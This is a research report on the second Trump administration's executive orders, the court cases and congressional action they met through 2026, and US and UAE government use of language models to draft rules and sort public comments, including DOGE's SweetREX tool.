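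At his busiest, President Carlos Menem of Argentina issued about seven emergency decrees a month, and Germany's presidents issued five or six. A government using language models could issue hundreds a month, each with pages of legal reasoning and its own statutory basis. Among the five countries, only Turkey's dismissals came near that scale, and the appeals against them took until 2023.

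## The United States since January 2025: orders, lawsuits and Congress

The United States since January 2025 is a better test of how the volume of executive orders affects independent courts. Trump's party controlled both chambers of Congress, but judges kept ruling against him. In 2025 he signed more executive orders than any president had in one year for more than 70 years.

### The pace of orders

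Trump signed 26 executive orders on 20 January 2025. The previous first-day record was Joe Biden's nine, according to USAFacts' *How many executive orders has each president signed?* By day 100 Trump had signed 143, compared with Franklin Roosevelt's 99 in 1933. Congress passed five laws in those hundred days, which Rudalevige calls a record low. By the end of 2025 Trump had signed 225 orders, five more than in his whole first term. The latest full count, in the States United Democracy Center's *Executive (Dis)Order*, was 292 by 22 October 2026, one more than George W. Bush signed in eight years.

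But Trump slowed down a great deal after the spring of 2025.

| Period | Executive orders | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 20–31 January 2025 | 46 | |
| February–April 2025 | 97 | 32 |
| May–August 2025 | 55 | 14 |
| September–December 2025 | 27 | 7 |
| January–April 2026 | 33 | 8 |
| May–August 2026 | 19 | 5 |
| 1 September–22 October 2026 | 15 | 9 |

Most of these figures come from monthly bulletins such as Ballotpedia's *October saw President Donald Trump's (R) lowest monthly executive order total*, which counted one order in October 2025. Ballotpedia counted two in July 2026. *Week in Review* (thatnoisytrump.com, 2026), an anonymous log of Trump's activities, recorded two in the four weeks from 26 October.

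Nearly half of Trump's 292 orders came in the first hundred days. By the summer of 2026 his pace had slowed to near the 1975 to 2024 average of 46 a year, or about four a month. The White House's claim that his pace had yet to slow is therefore wrong for executive orders. The surge lasted a few months, and Carrier and Carothers' finding that the United States moved faster than other backsliding democracies also describes that early period.

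The decline suggests that drafting capacity wasn't the main limit on the number of orders. Language models improved enormously between January 2025 and late 2026, yet Trump signed about four fifths fewer orders a month at the end of that period than at the beginning. His allies had spent much of his time out of office preparing texts for his return, so the early surge mostly shows how much people can draft with enough notice. AI might let a president produce a second surge without years of preparation, for example after an attack or a lost election.

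The count also exaggerates the change from Trump's first term. By 15 December 2025 he had issued 221 executive orders, 77 memoranda (which do much the same job) and 29 substantive proclamations, according to Pew Research Center's *Trump has already issued more executive orders in his second term* (2025). He was issuing orders at four times his first-term annual average, but the three types together at only about 2.4 times. Rudalevige explains that Trump turned what would once have been memoranda, or even press releases, into executive orders, including one about weak water pressure in American showers.

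### Six actions in court

The effect of an executive action depends on how soon a judge blocks it and on what the government does before then. Six of the most important actions of 2025 turned out very differently from one another.

| Action | Issued | First blocked | Outcome | What became irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthright citizenship order | 20 January | 23 January | Supreme Court struck it down on 30 June 2026 | Very little, because it never took effect |
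| Freeze on grants and loans | 27 January | 28 January | White House withdrew the memo on 29 January but went on withholding money | About $4 billion in foreign aid expired that September |
| Dismantling of USAID | 20 January (aid pause); headquarters closed 3 February | 7 February, in part | Agency closed on 1 July 2025 | Most programmes ended and the staff dispersed |
| Removals under the Alien Enemies Act | 14 March | 15 March | Supreme Court halted further removals from northern Texas that spring | More than 130 men spent four months in a Salvadoran prison |
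| Orders against law firms | 6 March (first order) | 12 March | Four firms won in the trial courts; the government appealed | Nine other firms made deals with Trump |
| Emergency tariffs | 1 February | 28 May, paused the next day | Supreme Court struck them down on 20 February 2026 | Losses that a refund doesn't cover |

Judges blocked four of the six within a week, while Trump was signing more than 40 orders a month. This suggests that volume alone doesn't overwhelm courts. However, these were among the most prominent cases in the country, and judges could put them first. A researcher who lost a small grant probably waited longer for a ruling.

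The birthright citizenship order is the clearest success for the courts. It never took effect, as Ms. Magazine's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Administration Attack on Birthright Citizenship* (2026) notes, so it did little lasting harm in the seventeen months before the final ruling. Five justices held that the order violated the Fourteenth Amendment. Brett Kavanaugh agreed only that it broke a federal statute, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court strikes down Trump’s birthright citizenship executive order in landmark decision* (2026).

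On 6 August 2026, Trump tried again with a narrower order. It targeted "birth tourism", meaning travel to the United States to have a child there, and the children of anyone the government considered an "alien enemy". By 11 August, the American Civil Liberties Union had asked a court to block it, according to ABC News' *Federal court asked to block Trump's 2nd executive order targeting birthright citizenship* (2026). On 2 September, Judge Deborah Boardman blocked the order in a separate case, according to Associated Press' *A judge blocks Trump's new bid to curb birthright citizenship* (2026). The government argued that the request was premature because agencies hadn't yet written guidance on the order. Boardman replied that the order required agencies to deny citizenship documents whatever the guidance said.

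One way AI might wear courts down is by rewriting blocked measures. Here, rewriting the order gained Trump less than four weeks, because the Supreme Court had just settled the main legal question. A language model could write a third version in minutes, but the same precedent would apply. The second order still did some harm while it lasted. Families told the court they were confused and afraid, some because a relative had been connected to a gang.

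The Alien Enemies Act case is the clearest example of an executive acting faster than a court. The 1798 act lets a president detain and remove citizens of an enemy country during a war or invasion. Trump signed a proclamation on 14 March 2025 applying the act to alleged members of a Venezuelan gang. The White House published it the next day, when the government already had people ready to fly out. That evening Judge James Boasberg told the government to turn back any planes in the air. The planes continued to El Salvador, where the men stayed in a maximum-security prison until a prisoner exchange sent them to Venezuela in July.

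Drafting played almost no part in the earlier removals of Venezuelans. The government needed one short proclamation, a day of secrecy and some aircraft. When it prepared to remove more Venezuelans from Texas in April, the detainees' lawyers found out in time, and the Supreme Court stopped the flights within hours, at about one in the morning.

The courts also moved quickly on USAID, the foreign aid agency, but they didn't save it. On 7 February a judge stopped the administration from putting 2,200 employees on leave. Two weeks later he lifted the block, partly because he thought federal employees had to take such complaints to specialized employment boards first. By 10 March the administration had cancelled 83 percent of the agency's programmes. A second judge ruled on 18 March that the dismantling was probably unconstitutional, and an appeals court suspended that ruling ten days later. The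 administration's speed mattered because an agency of more than 10,000 people is hard to reassemble once they have left. But the administration also won important rulings, and Congress, which had established the agency by statute, did not defend it.

On 29 August 2025, the administration asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The law lets a president withhold money for 45 days while Congress considers such a request, but this money would expire on 30 September, before the 45 days were up, even if Congress did nothing. A judge ordered the administration to spend it. On 26 September, the Supreme Court let the administration go on withholding about $4 billion, on the grounds that the law probably didn't allow the aid groups to sue over this. The administration was able to keep withholding the money because of when it made the request and how the Court read the law, not because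 the Court ruled too late.

The orders against law firms show that courts can't protect a firm that makes a deal with the president instead of suing. Trump told agencies to cancel contracts with firms that had represented his opponents and to keep the firms' staff out of federal buildings. Four firms sued and won, two before judges appointed by George W. Bush, one before an Obama appointee and one before a Biden appointee. Nine others promised about $940 million in free legal work for causes the president supported, some before he had signed an order against them.

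The lasting harm from the tariffs was mostly financial, and money is easier to give back than a job or four months of freedom. The government had refunded roughly $100 billion by August 2026, according to AFP's *Trump administration refunds roughly US$100 billion in tariffs* (2026). The rest has been harder to recover. Customs delayed the next phase of its refund system that month, saying it had to make sure other duties were unaffected (Law360, *Next Phase Of IEEPA Refund System 'Temporarily Delayed'*). In November lawyers in a class action asked a court to return the full $166 billion automatically to all eligible importers (Rogelberg, *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds*, 2026). Finkelstein warns in *Why Importers Should Assess IEEPA Refund Claims Now* that businesses that wait for instructions may miss the deadline to sue.

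CBS News' *How consumers can get a refund for Trump tariffs* reports that some refunds have reached consumers. But many people who paid higher prices will get nothing, and refunds won't reopen shops that the tariffs put out of business. This harm resulted from the courts' decision to leave the tariffs in place during the appeal.

Rudalevige describes another kind of order that courts can hardly check. Congress passed a law banning the TikTok app by wide margins, and the Supreme Court upheld it. Trump then issued a series of orders telling the attorney general not to enforce it. More judges or faster ones would have made no difference, because American judges rarely make a president enforce a law and few people can show that non-enforcement has injured them.

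### From universal injunctions to class actions

A universal injunction stops the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who haven't sued. Opponents of a president can therefore halt an order nationwide with one plaintiff and one judge. The government has to win in every court while its opponents need to win in only one, so administrations of both parties have objected to these injunctions.

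In *Trump v. CASA*, decided on 27 June 2025, the Supreme Court largely ended federal judges' practice of issuing orders that protect everybody, not only the people who sued. The vote was six to three, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority (Dwyer and Hutzler, 2025, *Supreme Court, in birthright citizenship case, limits judges' power*). Barrett reasoned that the Judiciary Act of 1789 gave federal judges only the kinds of remedy that English courts of equity used at the time, and that those courts had not issued such orders. The Court did not decide whether the birthright citizenship order was legal.

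Arthur (2025), writing for a group that favours less immigration, said in *SCOTUS Issues ‘Birthright Citizenship’ Opinion that Says Nothing About Birthright Citizenship* that universal injunctions "are dead". In the birthright case, a class-wide injunction replaced them less than two weeks after the ruling, within the thirty days the Court had given opponents before the order could start. On 10 July a judge in New Hampshire certified a nationwide class of affected children, meaning that a few of them could sue on behalf of all, and blocked the order for the whole class. *Supreme Court Preserves Birthright Citizenship*, a law firm's summary, reports that the Supreme Court affirmed this nationwide injunction in June 2026. Boardman also protected a class when she blocked the second order.

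Class actions are more demanding, however. The plaintiffs must show that they share a legal question and that the people who sue can fairly represent the others, and the government can contest each point. Showing this is easy when an order denies citizenship to a defined group of babies, but it would be much harder if an order harmed people in dozens of different ways. States can sometimes get broad relief for their residents, and courts can still annul an unlawful agency rule. *CASA* therefore left courts with ways to block unlawful orders but added some work to each challenge, which would matter more if a government issued hundreds of orders with different victims.

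### The emergency docket

A president who loses in a trial court can ask the Supreme Court to suspend the ruling while the appeal continues. The Court decides these requests on its emergency docket, usually after brief written arguments and no hearing, and sometimes without giving reasons. The George W. Bush and Obama administrations together made eight such requests in sixteen years. The second Trump administration made about thirty in 2025, and the Court sided with it at least partly in roughly four fifths of those it decided that year.

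These temporary rulings often settle the dispute in practice. In May 2025 a judge told the Education Department to take back nearly 1,400 employees it was dismissing. The Supreme Court suspended the order in July without explanation. Even if the employees eventually won, many would have new jobs by then, and the department would have spent years without them.

Other emergency rulings made the lawsuits more complicated. In April 2025 the Supreme Court held that eight states challenging the cancellation of certain teacher-training grants probably had to go to the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract disputes with the government. That court can award money but generally can't order an agency to restore a programme. Someone who challenges both a policy and the loss of a grant may now have to file two lawsuits.

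The success rate is high partly because the government chooses which defeats to take to the Supreme Court. It did not ask the justices to revive the orders against law firms, for example. The Court also turned Trump down on some important questions. In December 2025 it refused to let him deploy the National Guard in Chicago while that case continued. On midterm election day, according to thatnoisytrump.com, it rejected his request to stop California from counting disputed mail ballots, eight days after an appeals court turned down a similar request.

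The justices' views about the president's power over the executive branch explain this record better than a shortage of time does, because the justices acted quickly both for and against him. In May 2025, for instance, they let him keep two dismissed members of independent agencies out of office, and their 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* confirmed that he could remove such officials.

Party seems to matter more in the appeals courts than in the trial courts. *The New York Times* found that Trump's appointees to the appeals courts voted for his administration more than 90% of the time during 2025. Trial judges appointed by presidents of both parties regularly ruled against him. *The Washington Post* counted 337 lawsuits against the administration by mid-July 2025, and judges had ruled against it in 165 of them. Many of these rulings were temporary, so the administration may still win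 some of those cases.

### Thousands of detention cases

Volume did strain the courts in one area, immigration detention. In July 2025, immigration authorities adopted a new reading of a 1996 law. Until then, people who had lived in the country for years without permission could usually ask an immigration judge to release them on bond while their cases continued. The new reading treated them like people stopped at the border, whom the government can hold without a bond hearing.

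Detainees responded with habeas corpus petitions, which ask a federal judge to decide whether their detention is legal. By February 2026 they had filed more than 18,000 since Trump's return, according to ProPublica, more than under the previous three administrations combined. More than 300 trial judges had by then rejected the government's reading. The government kept detaining people under that reading, though in an ordinary dispute it might have changed its policy or waited for a higher court. Each detainee therefore needed a lawyer, a petition and a ruling.

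These petitions come closer to the backlog in the queueing calculation than anything in the record of executive orders. They shared a legal question, so courts should have been able to group them easily. But Congress has barred lower courts from issuing class-wide injunctions against the detention provisions, and the Supreme Court has held that detainees must generally file where the government is holding them. A judge in California certified a nationwide class in November 2025 and declared the policy unlawful, but many immigration judges kept refusing bond hearings. In February 2026 the appeals court that covers Texas, where many detainees are held, accepted the government's reading of the law.

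A change in legal doctrine that let one ruling bind the government everywhere could have removed much of the backlog, because most of the petitions would have been unnecessary. The backlog still caused strain, and a detainee could spend weeks in a cell waiting for even a quick ruling.

All 18,000 cases arose from a few pages of legal interpretation, and there were so many because of the number of arrests. A government that wanted to overload the courts would achieve more by applying one doubtful interpretation to tens of thousands of people than by writing hundreds of new orders. AI could help by choosing whom to detain or writing individual reasons for each decision.

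The government's lawyers had trouble keeping up too. After the administration sent thousands of immigration agents to Minnesota in the winter of 2025–26, petitions poured into the federal court there. In February a government lawyer who had taken on dozens of the cases told a judge she sometimes wished he would hold her in contempt so she could get some sleep. She was in court because the government had not carried out orders to release people. AI might have helped her write her briefs, but somebody still had to get the detention centres to comply.

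### Disobeyed court orders

On 28 January 2026, Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, published a list of 96 court orders that he said the immigration authorities had violated in 74 cases that month. Schiltz, a conservative appointed by George W. Bush, wrote that they had probably disobeyed more orders in January than some agencies had in their entire existence. He complained that the administration had sent immigration agents to Minnesota without arranging for anyone to handle the lawsuits that were bound to follow.

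Some of these violations may have come from disorganization rather than defiance, but a detainee held after a judge has ordered their release suffers the same harm either way. An overloaded government can therefore weaken a court even when the judge has plenty of time.

In other cases the resistance looks more deliberate. In the *Washington Post* study, plaintiffs or judges accused the administration of defying or obstructing the courts in 57 of the 165 cases it had lost, about a third. On 10 February 2025 a judge in Rhode Island found that the government was still freezing money he had ordered it to release. In March the government sent Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador despite an earlier ruling that forbade his removal there. The Supreme Court told the government on 10 April to facilitate his return, but it did not bring him back until June. The administration denied defying the courts,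 and accusations are weaker evidence than judicial findings, but judges made such findings in several of the most serious cases.

The usual penalty for disobeying a court is contempt. Boasberg found in April 2025 that there was probable cause to hold officials in contempt over the flights to El Salvador, but appeals judges repeatedly halted his inquiry during the rest of that year. Courts also depend on the executive branch to enforce criminal penalties, and a president can pardon people convicted of criminal contempt. Faster rulings wouldn't solve this problem, because a government willing to ignore a court order can ignore it however quickly it is issued.

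### What Congress did

Congress had a fast procedure for ending the emergencies behind the tariffs, and the Senate evidently had time to use it when it wanted to. On 2 April 2025 it voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency that Trump had declared over Canada, with four Republicans joining the Democrats. In late October it passed three more resolutions in three days, against tariffs on Brazil, Canada and most of the rest of the world.

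The House didn't vote on these resolutions because its Republican leaders had kept members from forcing a vote. Members can normally force one after a committee has had a resolution for a fixed number of calendar days, but in March 2025 the House adopted a rule under which the remaining days of its session did not count. The leaders later extended the arrangement to the end of January 2026. On 10 February the House refused, by 217 votes to 214, to extend it again, and the next day it passed its resolution on Canada by 219 to 211, with six Republicans in favour. The Supreme Court struck down the tariffs nine days later.

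Once a handful of Republican votes allowed the House to consider the question, the House settled it in a day. The majority had chosen to delay for almost a year, and the number of orders Trump had issued had nothing to do with it. Even then, he could have vetoed the resolution, and neither chamber was close to the two thirds needed to override him.

During 2025 the Government Accountability Office found that the administration had illegally withheld money for electric vehicle chargers, libraries and museums, Head Start preschools and medical research. Rudalevige cites a study that counted no such findings under Obama, eight in Trump's first term and two under Biden. The head of the office can sue to make a president release money, but Gene Dodaro, who held the post until his term ended in December 2025, did not.

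In July 2025 Congress agreed to Trump's request to cancel about $9 billion in spending it had already approved, most of it foreign aid. Almost all Republicans voted with him, and their voters gave them little reason to do otherwise. In a September 2025 survey by Pew Research Center, 51 percent of Americans thought Trump was doing too much by executive order, but only 23 percent of Republicans and people who leaned Republican agreed.

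Republicans in Congress declined to help Trump on birthright citizenship. After the June 2026 ruling, he called for a law adopting his view. House Speaker Mike Johnson answered, "You got to amend the Constitution to fix this," according to Brookings. An amendment requires the approval of two thirds of both chambers and three quarters of the states, so Trump's remaining option was another executive order, which he issued within weeks.

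### After the midterms

Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, and within a week Trump was casting doubt on the results, according to thatnoisytrump.com. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will set the agenda in any chamber they control, so the majority there will no longer suspend the deadlines for voting on resolutions against the president's emergency declarations. They can also demand documents, question officials under oath about disobeyed court orders and refuse to pass spending bills that don't protect the money Congress has already approved.

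Democrats in Congress won't be able to repeal orders without Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Most attempts would fail for lack of votes long before Congress ran out of time. Withholding money would be more effective, because he needs new funding from Congress every year, but it could also shut down much of the government.

Trump may respond by signing more orders. In 2025 he governed by order even though his party controlled both chambers, and he will have more reason to do so if they oppose him. But a hostile Congress doesn't always lead a president to sign more orders. Pew Research Center counts 200 in Clinton's first term and 164 in his second, when Republicans controlled both chambers throughout. If Trump did begin another surge, congressional committees with limited staff would have to decide which orders to investigate while perhaps a dozen new ones arrived each week. For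 the first time since his return, a lack of time could seriously constrain a chamber that wants to resist him.

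## How governments have used AI to draft rules and orders

The US government has clearly used language models to review regulations and sort public comments, but the evidence that it has used them to write binding texts is weaker. In the table, "documented" means official records support the claim, "reported" means the claim comes from journalists' accounts, and "alleged" means someone has made the claim without direct evidence.

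| Use of AI | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation Department plan to draft rules with Google's Gemini | Reported | Internal records and six employees |
| AI draft of an aviation rule | Reported | One employee |
| DOGE's pitch for a repeal tool, SweetREX, at the housing department | Documented | The department's own files |
| AI drafting of repeals at the consumer finance bureau | Reported | A claim by DOGE in a leaked presentation |
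| Treasury tool that finds rules to repeal and drafts the documents | Documented | The Treasury's own list of AI uses |
| AI sorting of comments at the Transportation Department | Documented | The department's plans for AI |
| AI review of comments at the Education Department | Alleged | A lawsuit |
| AI-written executive orders in January 2025 | Alleged | Style and formatting |
| Trump's questions to the chatbot Grok | Reported | Unnamed officials |
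| AI-assisted lawmaking in the United Arab Emirates | Documented, as a plan | A cabinet announcement |

### The Transportation Department

In December 2025 more than 100 Transportation Department employees, including senior lawyers, watched a demonstration of the department's version of Gemini. ProPublica described the event in January 2026, based on records and interviews. The presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. He asked the audience for a topic, typed in some keywords and got something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document an agency publishes to begin notice and comment. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the rule itself, which would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

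The presenter reportedly called most of that explanation "word salad". He wasn't worried that Gemini might invent facts, because staff would correct the drafts.

According to notes that ProPublica read, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said at a meeting the following month that he wanted rules to go from idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. Getting a first draft out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes, he said. He added that the department was "flooding the zone" and wanted rules that were "good enough," not perfect or even very good.

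People in politics usually use "flooding the zone" to mean producing more than opponents can respond to. Zerzan's remark is therefore the closest an American official is known to have come to endorsing the strategy behind the backlog argument. But he may have meant only that the department would issue a lot of rules, and the notes of one meeting aren't enough to tell which he meant.

Zerzan had called the department the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica they knew of no plan to write rules with AI at other agencies. Two of them doubted his claim, and one called it "very much a marketing thing". Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, took the department's plan more seriously and compared it to having a high school intern write the rules. The best evidence that the plan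 was more than marketing came from an employee who said the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule.

No published account seems to have identified that rule since, or shown that Gemini wrote any regulation now in force. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, August 2026) described a more modest use at the department, where AI agents sort public comments by subject and assess their tone.

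### DOGE's plan to repeal half of all regulations

DOGE had a much bigger project, a tool that would analyse around 200,000 federal regulations and find the ones no statute required. *The Washington Post* obtained a DOGE presentation about it in July 2025. The goal was to eliminate half by the first anniversary of Trump's return to office (Ha, 2025, *DOGE has built an AI tool to slash federal regulations*). The tool would draft the paperwork and lawyers would edit it. According to the *Post*, DOGE also claimed in the presentation that AI had written all of the "deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Nobody outside DOGE seems to have confirmed this.

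Much more is known about the Department of Housing and Urban Development. DOGE put Christopher Sweet, a University of Chicago undergraduate, to work on its regulations, and a tool called SweetREX is named after him. He told colleagues it ran mainly on Gemini, according to WIRED's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*. Democracy Forward, a legal group that has sued the administration many times, later obtained the slides and instructions DOGE had given to housing officials.

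FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes the process in those files. SweetREX would read every housing regulation and recommend keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it. Lawyers would review the recommendations, and the staff who ran each programme would decide. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) adds that the tool's criteria included whether a rule imposed costs on business, limited innovation or classified people by race.

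Officials formally stayed in control throughout, but DOGE told them to treat the proposed eliminations as "the default case". They had to enter a reason in a spreadsheet to keep a rule, but didn't have to write anything if they agreed to delete it. A busy official with hundreds of rows to review would presumably accept most of the deletions. Defaults seem to matter inside an agency for much the same reason they matter between a president and a legislature.

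DOGE said SweetREX would cut rulemaking time by at least 90 percent. For example, it estimated that the tool would reduce the time needed to review more than 100,000 public comments from 36 hours of human work to 2.4 hours. (Jacobin gives less than half an hour for the tool, possibly because its figure leaves out human review.) But 36 hours would give people only about 1.3 seconds per comment, so that estimate can't be right. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the work often took weeks, even on rules the department wanted to finish quickly. The true saving could therefore be larger than DOGE claimed, but only if officials trusted the tool's summary, since they couldn't check much of it in 2.4 hours.

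It isn't clear that the department repealed or wrote any rule because of SweetREX, and its public list of AI uses doesn't mention the tool. The administration's official accounting, *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192*, reports 646 deregulatory actions across the government for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. One action can repeal several rules, but the total is still far below 100,000.

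The Treasury has a similar tool. The department reported that the tool can identify regulations to repeal and draft the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026). It is unknown how often Treasury staff use it or how much of its text they keep.

### AI and public comments

Agencies have used software to sort public comments for years. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled at a July 2026 panel that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by hand. He thought software now did this quickly and rather effectively, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*.

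Newer tools also classify comments by meaning. Lee reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses one to label each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral. These labels are of limited use because an agency has to answer significant objections, not count votes. One letter from an engineer identifying a flaw in a braking standard may matter more than ten thousand copies of a form letter. A tool that sorts 99 percent of comments correctly could still miss the objection that would persuade a court to annul the rule.

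Officials could also use the tools to avoid reading objections. Jonathan Walter, of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, suggested at the panel that an agency might tell a model to discard any comment that mentioned race or gender. There is no evidence that an agency has done this, but DOGE did something similar with grants. In 2025 its staff asked ChatGPT whether grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities involved diversity, equity and inclusion, and told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters. This became public only through a lawsuit over the cancelled grants.

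The public can also use AI to produce large amounts of text. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, describes a proposal by Southern California's air pollution authority to phase out gas appliances. More than 20,000 AI-generated comments opposed the proposal, and the authority rejected it. The comments may not have decided the vote, but companies and campaigners can evidently overwhelm an agency with text as easily as it can overwhelm them.

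### Lawsuits for disclosure

Most of what the public knows about SweetREX comes from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which normally gives an agency 20 working days to decide whether to release records. Agencies have often missed this deadline when the requests concern AI. Between June and August 2025, Democracy Forward asked four agencies, including the housing department and the Office of Management and Budget, for records such as the prompts their staff had given AI systems and the answers the systems gave. It sued them later that year. In their reply, the U.S. Office of Personnel Management (2026) and the other three agencies denied breaking the law but admitted that they had not decided any of the requests when the suit was filed. Democracy Forward has brought another case against the housing and State departments.

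Student Defense (2025), a group that represents students, sued the Education Department over its alleged use of AI to review and answer comments. The group had asked the department in July 2025 whether it was doing this and got no reply. The lawsuit is evidence that the department did not reply, but not of how it handled the comments.

In July 2026 Lauren Harper, of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, reported that the housing department had withheld more than 100 documents about DOGE's use of AI to pick out regulations. The department relied on an exemption that protects officials' internal discussions, and described some of the records as "draft of AI prompt" or "deliberative AI input", according to Revolving Door Project's *Tracking Uses of AI in the Trump Administration* (2026). Harper could find no precedent for this.

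The department's argument is plausible. An official who tries out an idea on a chatbot is doing something like sending a colleague a tentative email, which the exemption is meant to cover. But a prompt can also be an instruction that largely determines the result. If DOGE told a model to presume that every rule should be eliminated, that instruction could support an argument in court that the agency had made up its mind before it looked at the evidence.

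### The executive orders of January 2025

In the first days of Trump's second term, several commentators accused his staff of using AI to write executive orders. @crgibs collected their evidence in *Did Trump Aides Use AI Program To Write 'Slipshod' Executive Orders?*. An order on Alaska contained a list with every item numbered one. Mark Joseph Stern, who covers the Supreme Court for *Slate*, said the orders were "obviously assisted by AI". The order renaming the Gulf of Mexico praised fisheries "teeming with snapper, shrimp, grouper, stone crab", and the lawyer Raffi Melkonian was certain that AI had written it.

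These claims rest on style alone. Copying text from a word processor to a web page often produces a list in which every item is numbered 1. The passage about the Gulf is bland, but people wrote bland paragraphs about fisheries before ChatGPT. Trump's allies had also spent years preparing orders for his return. No drafter, draft or prompt has come to light. Aides may have used a chatbot for some of the orders, but the evidence doesn't show how Trump managed to sign so many at once.

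Records of what the White House typed into chatbots could settle the matter. Democrats in Congress have asked for those records to be kept, but for a different reason. On 1 October 2026 *TIME* reported that Trump had questioned Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, during an Oval Office meeting with Musk in December 2025. He asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok replied that many would probably celebrate. Trump ordered the capture a few weeks later.

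On 28 October Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on two House committees, argued in a letter to Trump that anything he or his staff had typed into a chatbot as part of their official duties, and the replies, belonged to the United States and that the law required him to preserve it (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). They asked for a briefing by 11 November, according to *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026), which also says there is no evidence that Grok determined the operation. An administration official answered that the White House keeps all the records the law requires (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026).

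Raskin and Garcia were worried about war and national security, but the records they described would include any prompt that an aide had used to draft an executive order. As members of the minority they could only ask, but a majority can issue subpoenas, so Cortellessa (2026), in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, saw the letter as a preview of the scrutiny Trump would face if Democrats won the House. The public will probably have to wait until 2034, because it can't normally request a president's records until five years after he leaves office.

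### The United Arab Emirates

The most ambitious announcement came from the United Arab Emirates, whose government faces few checks on its power. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would use AI to help write and amend laws. The system would connect federal and local laws with court rulings and public service data, so that it could track the effects of a law and suggest changes. The *Financial Times* reported at the time that the government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster.

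The plan goes beyond anything in Washington, because the model would suggest which laws to change as well as draft them. The 70 percent figure is only a forecast, however. The UAE is also a poor test of whether AI drafting weakens legislatures, because its Federal National Council can debate bills and propose amendments but can't block them. Faster drafting is convenient for rulers who already control legislation, but it gives them little more power over a parliament.

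### Whether drafting was the bottleneck

AI models can now do much of the writing of rules, so American agencies should be finishing more of them if writing was what held them back. The administration does plan to finish more. Its 2026 regulatory agenda, published in July, lists 3,326 planned rulemakings, the most in any comparable edition for ten years, according to American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026). Agencies expect to act on 2,518 of them within a year. Of those that agencies have classified under Trump's deregulation order, about three quarters would loosen rules.

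Agencies issued 2,441 final rules in 2025, a quarter fewer than the 3,248 issued in 2024 and the lowest number since record-keeping began in the mid-1970s, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump slashed rulemaking in 2025. The hard part starts in 2026*. From October 2025 to early July 2026, American Action Forum counted 109 final rules with a measured economic effect.

Neither figure isolates the effect of AI, so they don't show that it has filled the agenda with plans that agencies can't carry out. The 2026 total is only 54 higher than the total for 2020, when agencies had no such tools. The Transportation Department has the most deregulatory plans of any agency, with 230, but it had 55 more in the September 2025 edition, three months before the Gemini demonstration.

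The low number of completed rules also has ordinary explanations. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Reviewing the Second Trump Administration’s First Year with RegStats* points out that rulemaking usually slows in a president's first year. Trump told agencies to repeal ten rules for each one they issued, and many of the people who write rules had left. AI might have kept the total from falling further, but these numbers wouldn't show it. A proper test would compare similar rules that staff wrote with and without a model, which is impossible while agencies keep their use of AI secret.

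The number of rules is also a poor measure of their importance. Using the agencies' own estimates, American Action Forum puts the net savings from rules finalized in those nine months at about $1.1 trillion, nearly all of it from one rule. In that rule, the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for its limits on car emissions. A government that wants to undo a few policies of that size has little need for hundreds of AI-written rules. *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* (Leahey, 2026) breaks rules down into the separate duties they impose, but that doesn't show who or what wrote them.

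The timetable is better evidence than the totals. Even if the Transportation Department met Zerzan's target of 30 days for a draft and its staff answered every comment overnight, a significant rule would still take about eight months, including the two White House reviews, the comment period and the wait before it takes effect. Cutting the first draft from three weeks to 20 minutes would save less than a tenth of that time.

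Eight months would still be a great improvement for rules that now take five years or more. But Skerry, who opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, writes that the largest challenge for agencies is "corporate and political opposition" to finishing rules. She has an interest in saying AI isn't needed, but McGarity, who wanted faster rulemaking, said much the same about high-stakes rules.

### How much text officials can check

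In *Some First Principles*, published in April 2026, Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, argues that an agency should use no more AI-written text than it can review. Ascher notes that a model's text reads equally well whether or not it is accurate, so someone has to verify it. The officials who can do so have limited time, and if they receive more text than they can evaluate, their oversight means little.

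Ascher adds that an agency shouldn't use a model for tasks where checking the answer takes as much effort as working it out. A lawyer can easily confirm that a rule is consistent with one court decision, but confirming that it's consistent with every relevant decision would mean redoing the research. He isn't sure whether summaries of public comments take less effort to check than to write, and suggests running a model on old rulemakings to see whether it finds the objections that officials found.

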